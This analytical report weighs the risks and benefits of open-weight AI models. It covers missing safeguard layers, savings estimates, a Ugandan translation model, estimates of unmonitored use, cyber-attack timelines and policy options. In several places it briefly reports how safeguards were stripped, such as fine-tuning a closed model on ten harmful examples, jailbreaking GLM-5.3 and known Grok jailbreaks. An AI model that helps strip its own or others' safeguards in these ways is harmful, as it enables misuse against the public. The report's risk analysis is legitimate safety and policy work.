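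Counting the missing layers is only a first step in sorting deployments. Claude's app and the hospital's R1 are each missing one layer, but the hospital gave up its outside host, while the Claude user never had an employer checking the work. Adding up the layers' scores would be worse, because two weak layers aren't equivalent to one strong layer. Someone who gets past a model's refusals may get past a similar filter in the same way.

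The estimated size of the problem also depends on how many safeguard layers must be missing for a use to count. If one is enough, nearly every private chatbot user counts, including everyone who uses ChatGPT at home. If all four must be missing, the count includes only people running altered models on their own machines, most of whom scans cannot reach. An official who hears that millions of people use AI without safeguards should ask which layers are missing and which harm they are meant to prevent.

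## Valuing the access that open models give

Someone running an open-weight model without safeguards may still be better off than if they had no AI, or could only get it through a service they can't afford. To weigh the risks fairly, an analyst has to estimate what open weights give people that a closed service wouldn't. Researchers have estimated the monetary value of one of these gains, lower cost. The evidence for the others comes mostly from individual cases.

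### What supporters want from open weights

The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), attributes much of the growth in open models to their low cost for the performance they offer. It adds that people want to inspect and modify a model, keep their data private and decide how the model runs. 张 (2026) reports in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, that some African developers compare using a commercial American model to renting a house and downloading a Chinese one to owning a home.

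Having your own copy of a model has practical advantages. Banks can keep customers' identity documents on their own servers, as allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) points out. A small enough model runs offline on a laptop or phone. No supplier can switch off a downloaded copy. In June 2026, the United States abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, causing massive disruption for companies and governments abroad that used them, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. A ministry running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected.

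Security teams sometimes need a model that won't refuse to discuss an attack, as Hugging Face did in July. Safety researchers can test an open-weight model without asking its developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They can also study its internal workings or retrain it to see how easily its refusals can be removed. Most of what outsiders know about missing safeguards in open models comes from this access.

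The Open Source Initiative, which supports open models, argues that users who have a model's weights but not its training data and code may be unable to fully audit, adapt or secure it.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated how much money open models could save. They collected daily OpenRouter records of each model's tokens, hosts and prices from May to September 2025. They matched these with test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. They estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the world market for running language models.

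Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens that summer and open models $0.23, or 87% less. Demirer and colleagues also found an 87% gap, but between models with equal scores. Nagle and Yue compared whatever models people were using, so part of their gap reflects the higher quality of some closed models.

They then calculated what customers could have saved:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open model that scored higher on a test and cost less.
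2. Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it and worked out the new bill.
3. They repeated this with four tests and three ways of choosing among several suitable open models. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.
4. They applied the 70.6% to an estimate of the whole market in 2025, $35.1 billion, which gave $24.8 billion.

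The market estimate is shaky. Nagle and Yue started from $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, based on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, and assumed that spending would keep growing exponentially. Under that assumption, customers would have had to spend about three times as much in the second half as in the first. The total ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, depending on how they sized the market and which savings rate they applied.

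The $24.8 billion is what customers would have saved by switching, but they hadn't switched. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, calls it a saving for the global AI economy. That is misleading because Nagle and Yue think the price gap comes mainly from competition among hosts, in which case most of the customers' gain would be lost revenue for closed developers.

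Nagle and Yue also estimated the benefit that open models were already providing. Without open models, their users would have moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, and paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. That is between a seventieth and a twentieth of the headline figure. The benefit is small because few people used open models then, and because closed developers also sell cheap models. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens roughly tripled by mid-2026, so the benefit is probably larger now. Neither figure includes self-hosted or fine-tuned models, which supporters of open release talk about most.

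### Are the models interchangeable?

The possible saving depends on the assumption that an open model with a higher test score can replace a closed one. In 2025, the open model Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, by 0.75 to 0.67, and on coding problems, by 0.52 to 0.46. Qwen cost about a tenth as much, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Either they were overpaying or GPT-4.1 had advantages that the tests didn't measure.

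Nagle and Yue list possible reasons of both kinds. Closed models may be safer or invent fewer facts, and their developers may be easier to hold responsible for failures. A company may also have spent months adapting its software to one model, and Eastwood notes that the $25 billion estimate doesn't subtract the cost of switching. But some buyers had not noticed the newer models, and some wrongly believed that using an open model would make their data public.

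The assumption is probably too generous, for two reasons. Three of the four tests use public questions, and open models trail closed ones by about twice as long on private questions, so some of the open models that won these comparisons would probably have lost on unfamiliar work. Nagle and Yue also assumed that each switch would leave the number of tokens unchanged. DeepSeek R1, which often came out ahead, uses many reasoning tokens, so its answers cost more than its token price suggests.

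Some later evidence points the other way. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models of similar price and measured ability. Zhang and colleagues, using more tests over a longer period, found no reliable difference. Customers also moved a great deal of work to open models in 2026, which shows that much of their work could be moved once the models were good enough.

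The Nigerian insurance company Curacel moved some of its work to Z.ai's GLM models, including coding, data extraction, classification and some customer requests, but keeps Western models for complex or sensitive tasks, according to allAfrica. If only half of the savings that Nagle and Yue counted were available, the total would be about $12 billion, before subtracting the cost of switching.

### Sunflower

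Uganda's Sunflower is a better test of the access argument because its developers published results. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, adapted two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 to the roughly 40 languages spoken in the country. Much of the text they needed wasn't online, so they scanned out-of-print books and textbooks and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station.

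They then continued training Qwen on about 750 million characters of this material. For the larger model, this took around eight hours on eight H200 chips, which would have cost about $190 at the assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Gathering the data and paying professional translators presumably cost far more. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work.

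To test the result, they used a language model to generate 100 English sentences on subjects such as farming advice, banking and emergencies, and had professionals translate them into 31 languages. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how closely its translations matched the professional ones, letter by letter. They also gave the Sunflower models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, where guessing would score about 25.

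| Model | Average translation score, 31 languages | Knowledge test, three languages |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.40 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.35 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.29 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B, unmodified | 0.19 | 28.2 |

Sunflower translated better than every rival in 24 of the 31 languages. The extra training doubled Qwen's translation score, and outsiders can't do that kind of training without the weights. But a farmer who asks when to plant also needs correct facts, and Sunflower did much worse on the knowledge test than GPT-4o, a closed model that was already more than a year old. Volunteers who tried Sunflower found that it sometimes made up answers or replied in a related language.

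News reports say that Sunflower gives farmers weather updates and advice, but no published study seems to have measured whether their harvests or incomes improved. It is also unclear how many people use Sunflower. In August 2026, Sunbird AI's Hugging Face page showed between 36 and 869 downloads for each Sunflower model. Those counts exclude people who use Sunbird AI's own service, as a farmer probably would.

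For newer work, Sunbird AI also used Google's Gemma. Munga attributes the choice to the practical advantages of small models that run on phones and understand speech. allAfrica instead attributes it to Sunflower's earlier answers, which favoured Beijing on China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions. Both reasons may have played a part. Sunbird AI also continued to use Chinese models, releasing *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, which covers 67 African languages.

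Some of the political slant may come from local training material rather than from Beijing. When the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower why Ugandan MPs' pay was so high, the model's answer was that the pay reflected their hard work and the need to attract talent. The group worries that governments could use such models to control what people read in languages that global companies neglect.

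The Gemma version covers 69 languages and accepts speech. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B*, this early release got about one word in six wrong when transcribing Swahili and half the words wrong in Luganda. A farmer speaking Luganda would often have to repeat the question.

### Cost claims and missing results

Sentai Simons, the founder of Kenya's JibuDocs, adapted a Chinese open model with about a million legal files to build a tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database. He spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons told Xinhua (*Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions*, 2026) that using Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and called this "the difference between having a business and not having a business".

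The million-dollar figure looks high. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each file has 5,000 tokens, or roughly ten pages, reading a million files once would cost $20,000 and writing out a clean copy of each would cost another $100,000. Simons may have been thinking of longer files, older prices or years of customer searches. The $120,000 total is still nearly five times what JibuDocs spent, so the saving is probably real but smaller than claimed. Chinese state media have an interest in publishing such stories, and Xinhua gives no figures on the tool's accuracy or number of users.

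The evidence for education is weaker. 张 says that Nigerian developers are using Chinese models to build study tools for high-school students, but gives no results. Sunbird AI has published a Gemma-based tutoring model, which showed 20 downloads in August 2026. A study of outcomes would have to compare pupils who used such a tool with similar pupils who didn't, and preferably also with others who used a free closed chatbot.

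The evidence is better for health, though it doesn't come from poor countries. Yang and colleagues' test of DeepSeek R1 supports using the model for hospital paperwork, which could save doctors a good deal of time. But the test used past records, so it can't show whether patients would benefit.

### Does restricting access weaken safety?

Some supporters argue that access improves safety as well as welfare. Gomes (2026) makes this case most fully in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries can't train a leading model, so downloading one is their main way to control their own AI. Gomes also argues that if governments restrict downloads without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unapproved tools, rely on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western rules, where regulators can see less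 of what they do.

Gomes adds that restricting downloads would not fix the technical weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers removed those of a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service. However, a company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen customers' data and close their accounts.

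The evidence that restrictions push people into hidden use is indirect. Gomes cites an American prosecution over the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither case involves a ban on open weights. The smuggling shows that some buyers get around controls, but not how many others gave up. Staff who turn to a banned public chatbot are mostly using a service whose developer can monitor them.

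Smuggling also weakens Gomes' own solution, which is to build security features into AI chips so that outsiders can verify how people use them, under an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate. Smuggled chips without these features could escape that system too. Gomes accepts that older chips would run outside it for years.

Limits on closed models give better evidence of displacement. DeepSeek's chatbot is most popular in countries where people have trouble getting American services, and researchers in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services, use Chinese open-weight models far more than researchers elsewhere do. Cutting people off from closed services may therefore push some of them towards models that nobody monitors. This is a reason to keep closed services available, but it doesn't show what limiting open releases would do.

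The effect of such a limit would depend on its timing and on who took part. No government can recall DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a ban now would mostly affect people who obey it. If only American developers stopped publishing weights, users could switch to Chinese models. But nobody can self-host a model whose weights no developer has released, and copies of older models soon fall behind the frontier. Gomes' argument is therefore strong against one country restricting existing models alone, but much weaker against several countries agreeing to limit future ones. Gomes concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

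### Who can use the access

Open models are free to download but of little use without a machine to run them on. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips needed for AI. China and the United States together had nearly as many cloud regions with those chips as the rest of the world. JibuDocs' whole $25,000 budget would rent a server for DeepSeek V4-Pro for about six weeks.

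Electricity is another limit. A server with eight H200 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, which a rural clinic with frequent power cuts couldn't supply. Small models avoid this problem, but compressing them too far makes them unreliable. In *Sunflower 14B GGUF*, Sunbird AI warns against relying on the three most compressed versions for accurate translation, and those are the versions that would fit on the weakest hardware.

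Skilled people are scarce too. Sunflower had 14 authors, including a former Google research scientist, and help from a university. A district school board could download the same Qwen files but would have little idea how to adapt them. Governments can't easily pay for this expertise. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that many governments have high debts and little room for expensive AI programmes, though they can still make it easier for businesses to use AI.

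Open weights also replace one kind of dependence with another. allAfrica notes that companies running their own models still depend on whoever sells them chips and cloud services. *Pushing Back from Big Tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that Africa's four biggest tech economies admit in their draft AI strategies that they rely too heavily on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta for infrastructure.

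The models come from a few developers, mostly Chinese. 张 cites a *New York Times* analysis that found 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face were Chinese. Developers cannot take back published copies, but they can stop publishing new models, and DeepSeek now requires separate approval before it releases weights. Because leading models go out of date within about a year, a country that depends on downloads for up-to-date AI needs those developers to keep releasing new ones. An American model could replace a Chinese one, as Gemma partly did in Uganda, but the best American open models are currently about six months behind the best Chinese ones.

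Finally, a cheap or free closed service may already be available to the same people. Google Translate supported more than 240 languages by March 2026, and Google was adding more African ones, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026). Sunflower's lead in translation dates from October 2025, and newer closed models may have narrowed it.

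Totals like Google's can hide gaps, however. Meta's translation model covers more than 50 African languages, but only four of the languages that Akera and colleagues targeted. A Ugandan who reads English and has a data plan may gain little from an open model, because they can already use ChatGPT for free. Someone who speaks only one of the smaller languages could gain much more, but the models are weakest in these languages, and Sunbird AI advises having a speaker check the output before anyone uses it.

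## Combining the estimates and weighing risk against access

No public figure covers near-frontier use without safeguards, but an analyst can build an estimate by starting with all open-weight use and taking successive shares of it:

total open-weight use × frontier-adjacent share × share that no host monitors × share where no review applies

Suppose that 5% of open-weight use involves frontier-adjacent models, 40% has no monitoring by a host, and 50% has no review by the organisation using the model or by a regulator. Multiplying 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 gives 0.01, or 1% of all open-weight use.

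### Shares that depend on each other

That multiplication works only if the shares are unrelated, and they aren't. A small model runs on a gaming PC, but a near-frontier one usually needs a server that rents for thousands of dollars a month, so most people probably use it through a hosting company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the risk of criminal misuse of the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because the models take so much computing power and skill to run.

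If people self-host only 10% of large-model use, the result is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.25%, a quarter of the first answer. The 40% could still be accurate as an overall average if they self-host about 42% of all other use.

The review share is also linked to the others, and the error could be in either direction. An organisation that can afford a large server often has lawyers and security staff who check what it does, but someone who pays extra to avoid hosts may be trying to avoid all checks.

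An analyst can fix this by measuring each share only within the group left by the previous step. That means estimating what share of frontier-adjacent use no host monitors, and then what share of that unmonitored use has no review. Multiplying these shares gives the right answer even if lack of monitoring and lack of review are closely linked. Nobody has published these shares, so the analyst has to guess some of them and say which ones.

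### The estimate in downloads

Lambert and Brand's totals imply about 1.7 billion downloads of language models in the year to March 2026. The estimates in the table are shares of that figure.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads in a year | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | Measured |
| Frontier-adjacent share | 1% | 3% | 5% | Partly measured |
| Share of those that no host monitors | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
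| Share of those with no review | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Result | 0.7 million | 13 million | 54 million | |
| Result as a share of all downloads | 0.04% | 0.75% | 3.2% | |

The share that no host monitors is high because hosts probably account for a small part of the downloads. The range for the share without review is wide because there is little evidence. Chinese hospitals mentioned assessing DeepSeek before 21 of their 58 known deployments. The other 37 may or may not have been assessed, so the share without an assessment could be anywhere from zero to 64%. For people running models at home, the share without review must be close to 100%.

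The download estimate is better read as an upper limit on the number of unobserved copies. Its middle result of 13 million can't be a count of working installations, because a model the size of GLM-5.2 needs at least four data-centre chips, and 13 million installations would need more than 50 million. Most of these downloads must be software tests, repeat requests or copies that nobody runs.

### The estimate in tokens

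OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026, and open models made up at least 60% of its traffic in June, which gives roughly 100 trillion open-model tokens a week.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-model tokens a week | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | Measured, from two dates |
| Frontier-adjacent share | 30% | 50% | 70% | Assumed, since large models dominate the traffic |
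| Share of those that no host monitors | 2% | 10% | 40% | Assumed |
| Share of those with no review | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Result | 0.12 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 22 trillion | |
| Result as a share of open-model tokens | 0.12% | 2.5% | 22% | |

Every request on OpenRouter goes through a host, so the unmonitored share here is traffic to hosts that could monitor it but don't. Self-hosted tokens would add to this, but adding 10 trillion would take more than 2,000 companies using as much as Airbnb. There may be that many, but nobody has counted them.

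The high result is nearly 190 times the low one. To see which unknown matters most, an analyst can fix one share at its middle value and let the others vary:

| Share fixed at its middle value | Lowest result | Highest result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 trillion | 22 trillion | 187 |
| Frontier-adjacent | 0.2 trillion | 16 trillion | 80 |
| No review | 0.3 trillion | 14 trillion | 47 |
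| No host monitors | 0.6 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 9 |

Better data on the amount of frontier-adjacent use that no host monitors would therefore help far more than better data on either of the other estimates. Hosts know how much of this use runs on their own servers and could publish the figure. These ranges are guesses, though, and good evidence that monitoring is nearly universal or nearly absent would change the ranking.

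The best guess from the two middle results, 0.75% of downloads and 2.5% of tokens, is that a low single-digit percentage of open-weight use involves near-frontier models running without a monitoring host or any review. The true figure could easily be ten times smaller.

The volume of unmonitored use also shows little about danger. The middle estimate of 2.5 trillion tokens a week would be enough for 25,000 of the long network attacks that AISI simulates, at 100 million tokens each, and the low estimate would be enough for 1,200. A criminal group needs a tiny fraction of either. The volume helps in judging how many people would lose something if access ended, but judging the harm takes a different method.

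### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. They applied it to automated searches for software flaws and to fake sexual images of real people. The table summarizes their analysis.

| Step | Searching for software flaws | Fake sexual images |
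|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who is behind it | Anyone from lone hackers to states | Individuals and online groups, often targeting people they know |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already had automatic tools | Photo editing and face-swapping already existed |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take images down |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many documented cases; users can train a model on one person's face |
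| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | Very hard, since the models run on a phone |
| Uncertainty | Will defenders keep their better access to tools? | How much happens on private channels? |
| Verdict in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Some of the disagreement about open models came from researchers answering different parts of the question.

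The estimate above counts only near-frontier use, so it misses fake images, one of the best-documented harms of open weights. Image models are nowhere near the frontier of language ability, and Lambert and Brand leave them out of their download count.

Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws has not held up well. They stated the assumptions behind it, including that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in 2024, but by late 2026 the comparison looks different against each of the three alternatives available to an attacker.

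The comparison with ordinary hacking tools favors critics of open models most. Fuzzers, which feed software random input until it crashes, have found flaws for decades, and free kits such as Metasploit package known attacks. Both still need a skilled person to do much of the difficult work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An expert could have done this without AI, but few criminals could have hired one at that price.

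A new release appears to add less risk when it is compared with the open models just before it than when it is compared with a fixed, older baseline. On average, Kimi K3 got about six steps further through AISI's 32-step network attack than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and that may look like a modest gain. But if five releases in a row each raise a risk by 10%, the total rises by 61%. An analyst should therefore compare every release with both its predecessors and a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in January 2025.

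How much risk an open model adds depends on which closed model the attacker could use instead. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time and never got past Claude's, so the added risk is large for someone whose only alternative is Claude. It is smaller for someone who could use Grok 4.5, which has known universal jailbreaks. Security teams also have legitimate reasons to search for flaws, so even a host that reads every request will struggle to tell attackers from defenders. But a closed developer can fix a weakness and ban an account, so an attacker who needs weeks of access has a reason to prefer a downloaded copy.

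Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company that makes GLM, so they have reasons to favour open release. Yet they recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Testers should measure what a skilled team could make the model do after further training, because one such team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. High hardware costs are therefore less reassuring, since someone who can't retrain a large model may still rent a server for a weekend and run a copy that another person has altered.

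### Time for defenders to prepare

If open models match a closed model's hacking ability some months later, defenders with early access to the closed model can use that time to find and fix flaws. How much harm the open models add therefore depends on how defenders use it.

This idea had its first large test in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months after the announcement. Epoch AI (2026) found a matching jump in the public catalogue of security flaws, with notable organisations publishing about 1,550 flaws rated high or critical in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos.

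These numbers are good evidence that defenders found flaws faster, but the flaws must also be fixed and the fixes installed. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do. If a software company takes one month to find a flaw and two to write a fix, and a hospital takes four to install it, the hospital is exposed for a month after attackers get their model. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look. A lag of four to seven months is probably enough for a browser that updates itself, but too short for a water plant that shuts down once a year for maintenance.

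In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare and "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell the tools that defenders would buy, but the letter's estimate of months fits the measured lag.

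The cryptography announcements of December 2026 are a much harder case. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods now in use online. Each made its discovery independently, during tests of models it hasn't released. The flaws don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, so the remedy is to move to those.

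Three days earlier, US agencies had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a news report in The Record. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to switch quickly.

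The two companies had planned to finish their own move several years from now but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. If an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses four to seven months after the announcement, it would do so between April and July 2027. The companies, which are among the best prepared in the world, would finish at about the same time, and most other organisations would still be working on their moves.

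That timetable is probably too pessimistic. The measured lag starts when a closed model becomes public, and these models haven't been released. It also comes from benchmark scores, and open models may take much longer to match rare mathematical discoveries than to match a score. But there are also reasons to worry. The companies made their discoveries some time before December and are keeping the exact dates secret. Other researchers now know there is something to find, and Anthropic points out that American labs aren't the only ones doing this research. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so a late move to the new standards won't protect messages they have already copied.

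The case also shows that closed developers can take precautions that open ones can't. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Secrecy is only a temporary protection, however, and it helps only if banks, governments and software makers use the time to switch to other cryptography.

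### A break-even calculation

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to trade benefits against risks, and that it leaves out what people lose when a developer doesn't release a model. The simplest way to fill that gap is a break-even calculation, which divides the yearly benefit by the damage from one serious incident. The result is the added yearly probability of such an incident at which the expected damage equals the benefit.

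By the upper estimate, open models were already saving their users $1.23 billion a year in 2025. If a serious incident would cost $100 billion, the break-even point is a rise of 1.23 percentage points in the annual chance of one. If open models raise that chance from 2% to 3%, they add $1 billion a year in expected damage, slightly less than the savings. If they raise it from 2% to 4%, they add $2 billion, which is more than the savings.

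The table uses the savings that Nagle and Yue estimated and three assumed sizes of incident.

| Yearly benefit | $10 billion incident | $100 billion incident | $1 trillion incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.8 billion: possible savings | 2.5 incidents a year | 25% | 2.5% |
| $12 billion: half of those savings | 1.2 incidents a year | 12% | 1.2% |
| $1.23 billion: actual savings, upper estimate | 12% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
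| $350 million: actual savings, lower estimate | 3.5% | 0.35% | 0.035% |

The first two rows count savings that customers mostly never made, and using them makes almost any risk look acceptable. The actual savings are a fairer starting point, although they have probably grown since 2025. They also leave out benefits that have no price, such as a translation tool for a language that no large company supports, or a hospital's ability to keep its records on site.

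Every row also includes the benefit of all open models, but a developer or regulator usually has to decide about one more release. If a new model adds a tenth to the $1.23 billion, the break-even point for a $100 billion incident drops to 0.12% a year. The benefit may not last long, because users move to newer models within a year or so, but the old weights stay available to anyone who wants to misuse them. The danger from old weights fades more slowly, as defenders fix the flaws those models can find.

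The calculation is weakest for rare disasters. An event with a probability of 0.12% a year would happen about once in 800 years, too rarely to measure its probability by observation. Estimates that small come from judgement, and careful people's estimates can differ tenfold. Risks with the same average loss can also differ greatly in severity. A 1% annual chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.001% annual chance of losing $100 trillion both average $1 billion a year, but a country can recover from the smaller loss, while $100 trillion is most of what the world produces in a year. If people die, a dollar figure is also a poor description of the loss.

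Finally, the people who gain are mostly not the people who lose. An insurer in Lagos saves money by using GLM, while the customers of a bank in Seoul may be harmed if someone uses an open model to break in. Adding their gains and losses together treats the total as all that matters and a dollar as worth the same to everyone. The second assumption probably undervalues what cheap models do for people in poor countries.

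### How the same evidence leads to opposite conclusions

Two well-informed people can agree that near-frontier open models add one percentage point a year to the chance of a serious incident and still disagree about whether to release them. One counts $12 billion in yearly benefits and expects an incident to cost $100 billion, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year and open release has a net benefit of $11 billion. The other counts the $1.23 billion that users were actually saving and fears a $1 trillion incident, so the expected damage is $10 billion a year and open release has a net loss of almost $9 billion. No published evidence rules out either set of assumptions.

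They may also disagree about what people would use instead. Someone who thinks attackers would otherwise use a badly protected closed model, or last year's open one, will see little added harm, while someone who thinks they would face a well-monitored service will see a lot. Beliefs about defenders matter just as much. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, depending on how well each can withstand the harm. Open models also help defenders, but whether they help enough depends on whether security teams get to a flaw before attackers do.

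People also disagree about what to do while the evidence is poor. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. Those who worry more about waiting point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take published weights back. Those who worry more about acting early reply that delaying release also harms people who had no other way to get the tool, and that a rule adopted in a hurry may outlast the danger.

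For most open-weight models, the case for access looks stronger than the case against it. They are small or more than a year old, similar models are already on thousands of computers, and withholding new ones like them would hinder ordinary users more than it would hinder criminals. Models made for fake sexual images are an exception, because they cause harm without being near the frontier. The case for access is weakest for the few models that lead in hacking, during the months after their release, when they can do things that earlier open models couldn't and many organisations haven't yet installed the fixes. People who accept all of this could still disagree about releasing a model like GLM-5.3 on a given date, mainly depending on how quickly they think hospitals, banks and water plants can update their software.

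## Comparing responses by their effect on spread and access

Governments and developers can act before a model is released, at the companies that host it, or in the organisations that use it. Comparing these options means asking how much use without safeguards each would prevent, how much it would reduce access, and whether it would still work if another developer released a similar model within months. Rivals do follow each other that closely, as GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in three consecutive months in the summer of 2026.

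### Barring models that people already have

No government can recall a published model, so most proposed bans limit who may use one. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their twelve recommendations also include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would have shown Cursor's customers that Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model.

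The chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees want to act early because of the experience with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They recall that American phone companies kept buying its cheap equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing an antenna, and DoorDash thought it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Finding the models is harder, because a renamed derivative may not show its origin.

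The bar would do little about missing safeguards. A contractor that replaced Qwen with a closed American model would gain the developer's monitoring, but one that put an American open model on the same server would not. The bar also wouldn't apply to criminals, hobbyists or foreign hospitals, because they aren't federal contractors. Access would hardly change either, because contractors can usually afford an alternative. Airbnb, for example, says its AI already runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The better argument for the bar is that a Chinese model might contain flaws that ordinary tests miss, which would matter a great deal in a power grid.

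A general ban would have greater drawbacks. Brookings argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and cites American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. In an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, the signatories accept that altered open models are hard to trace, but oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It is also unclear whether American law treats model weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

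Trade restrictions have similar limits. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had taken no such step over open-weight models by mid-October. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, but anyone can still download its GLM-5.3 model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish.

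*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes requiring safety tests for all models, whatever their country of origin. This requirement would also cover closed models with weak safeguards. But an American law couldn't make a Chinese developer wait for a test before publishing a model, so it would have to apply to American hosts and customers.

### When a developer holds back

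Developers can also decide not to publish. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues set out a detailed procedure for that decision, meant only for open models near the frontier. It has six steps:

1. Identify the misuse and accidents that open release makes more likely. They leave out loss of control over AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.
2. Set stricter limits than for a closed model. These depend on where people could run the model, who could get it, what it can do without its safeguards, and how much harm society could absorb.
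3. Test the worst case by deliberately retraining the model for harm, and compare the result with tools that already exist.
4. Sort the model into a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Put protections in place before release, since most later ones depend on the developer's control of the servers.
6. Divide responsibility among the developer, the hosts and anyone who adapts the model.

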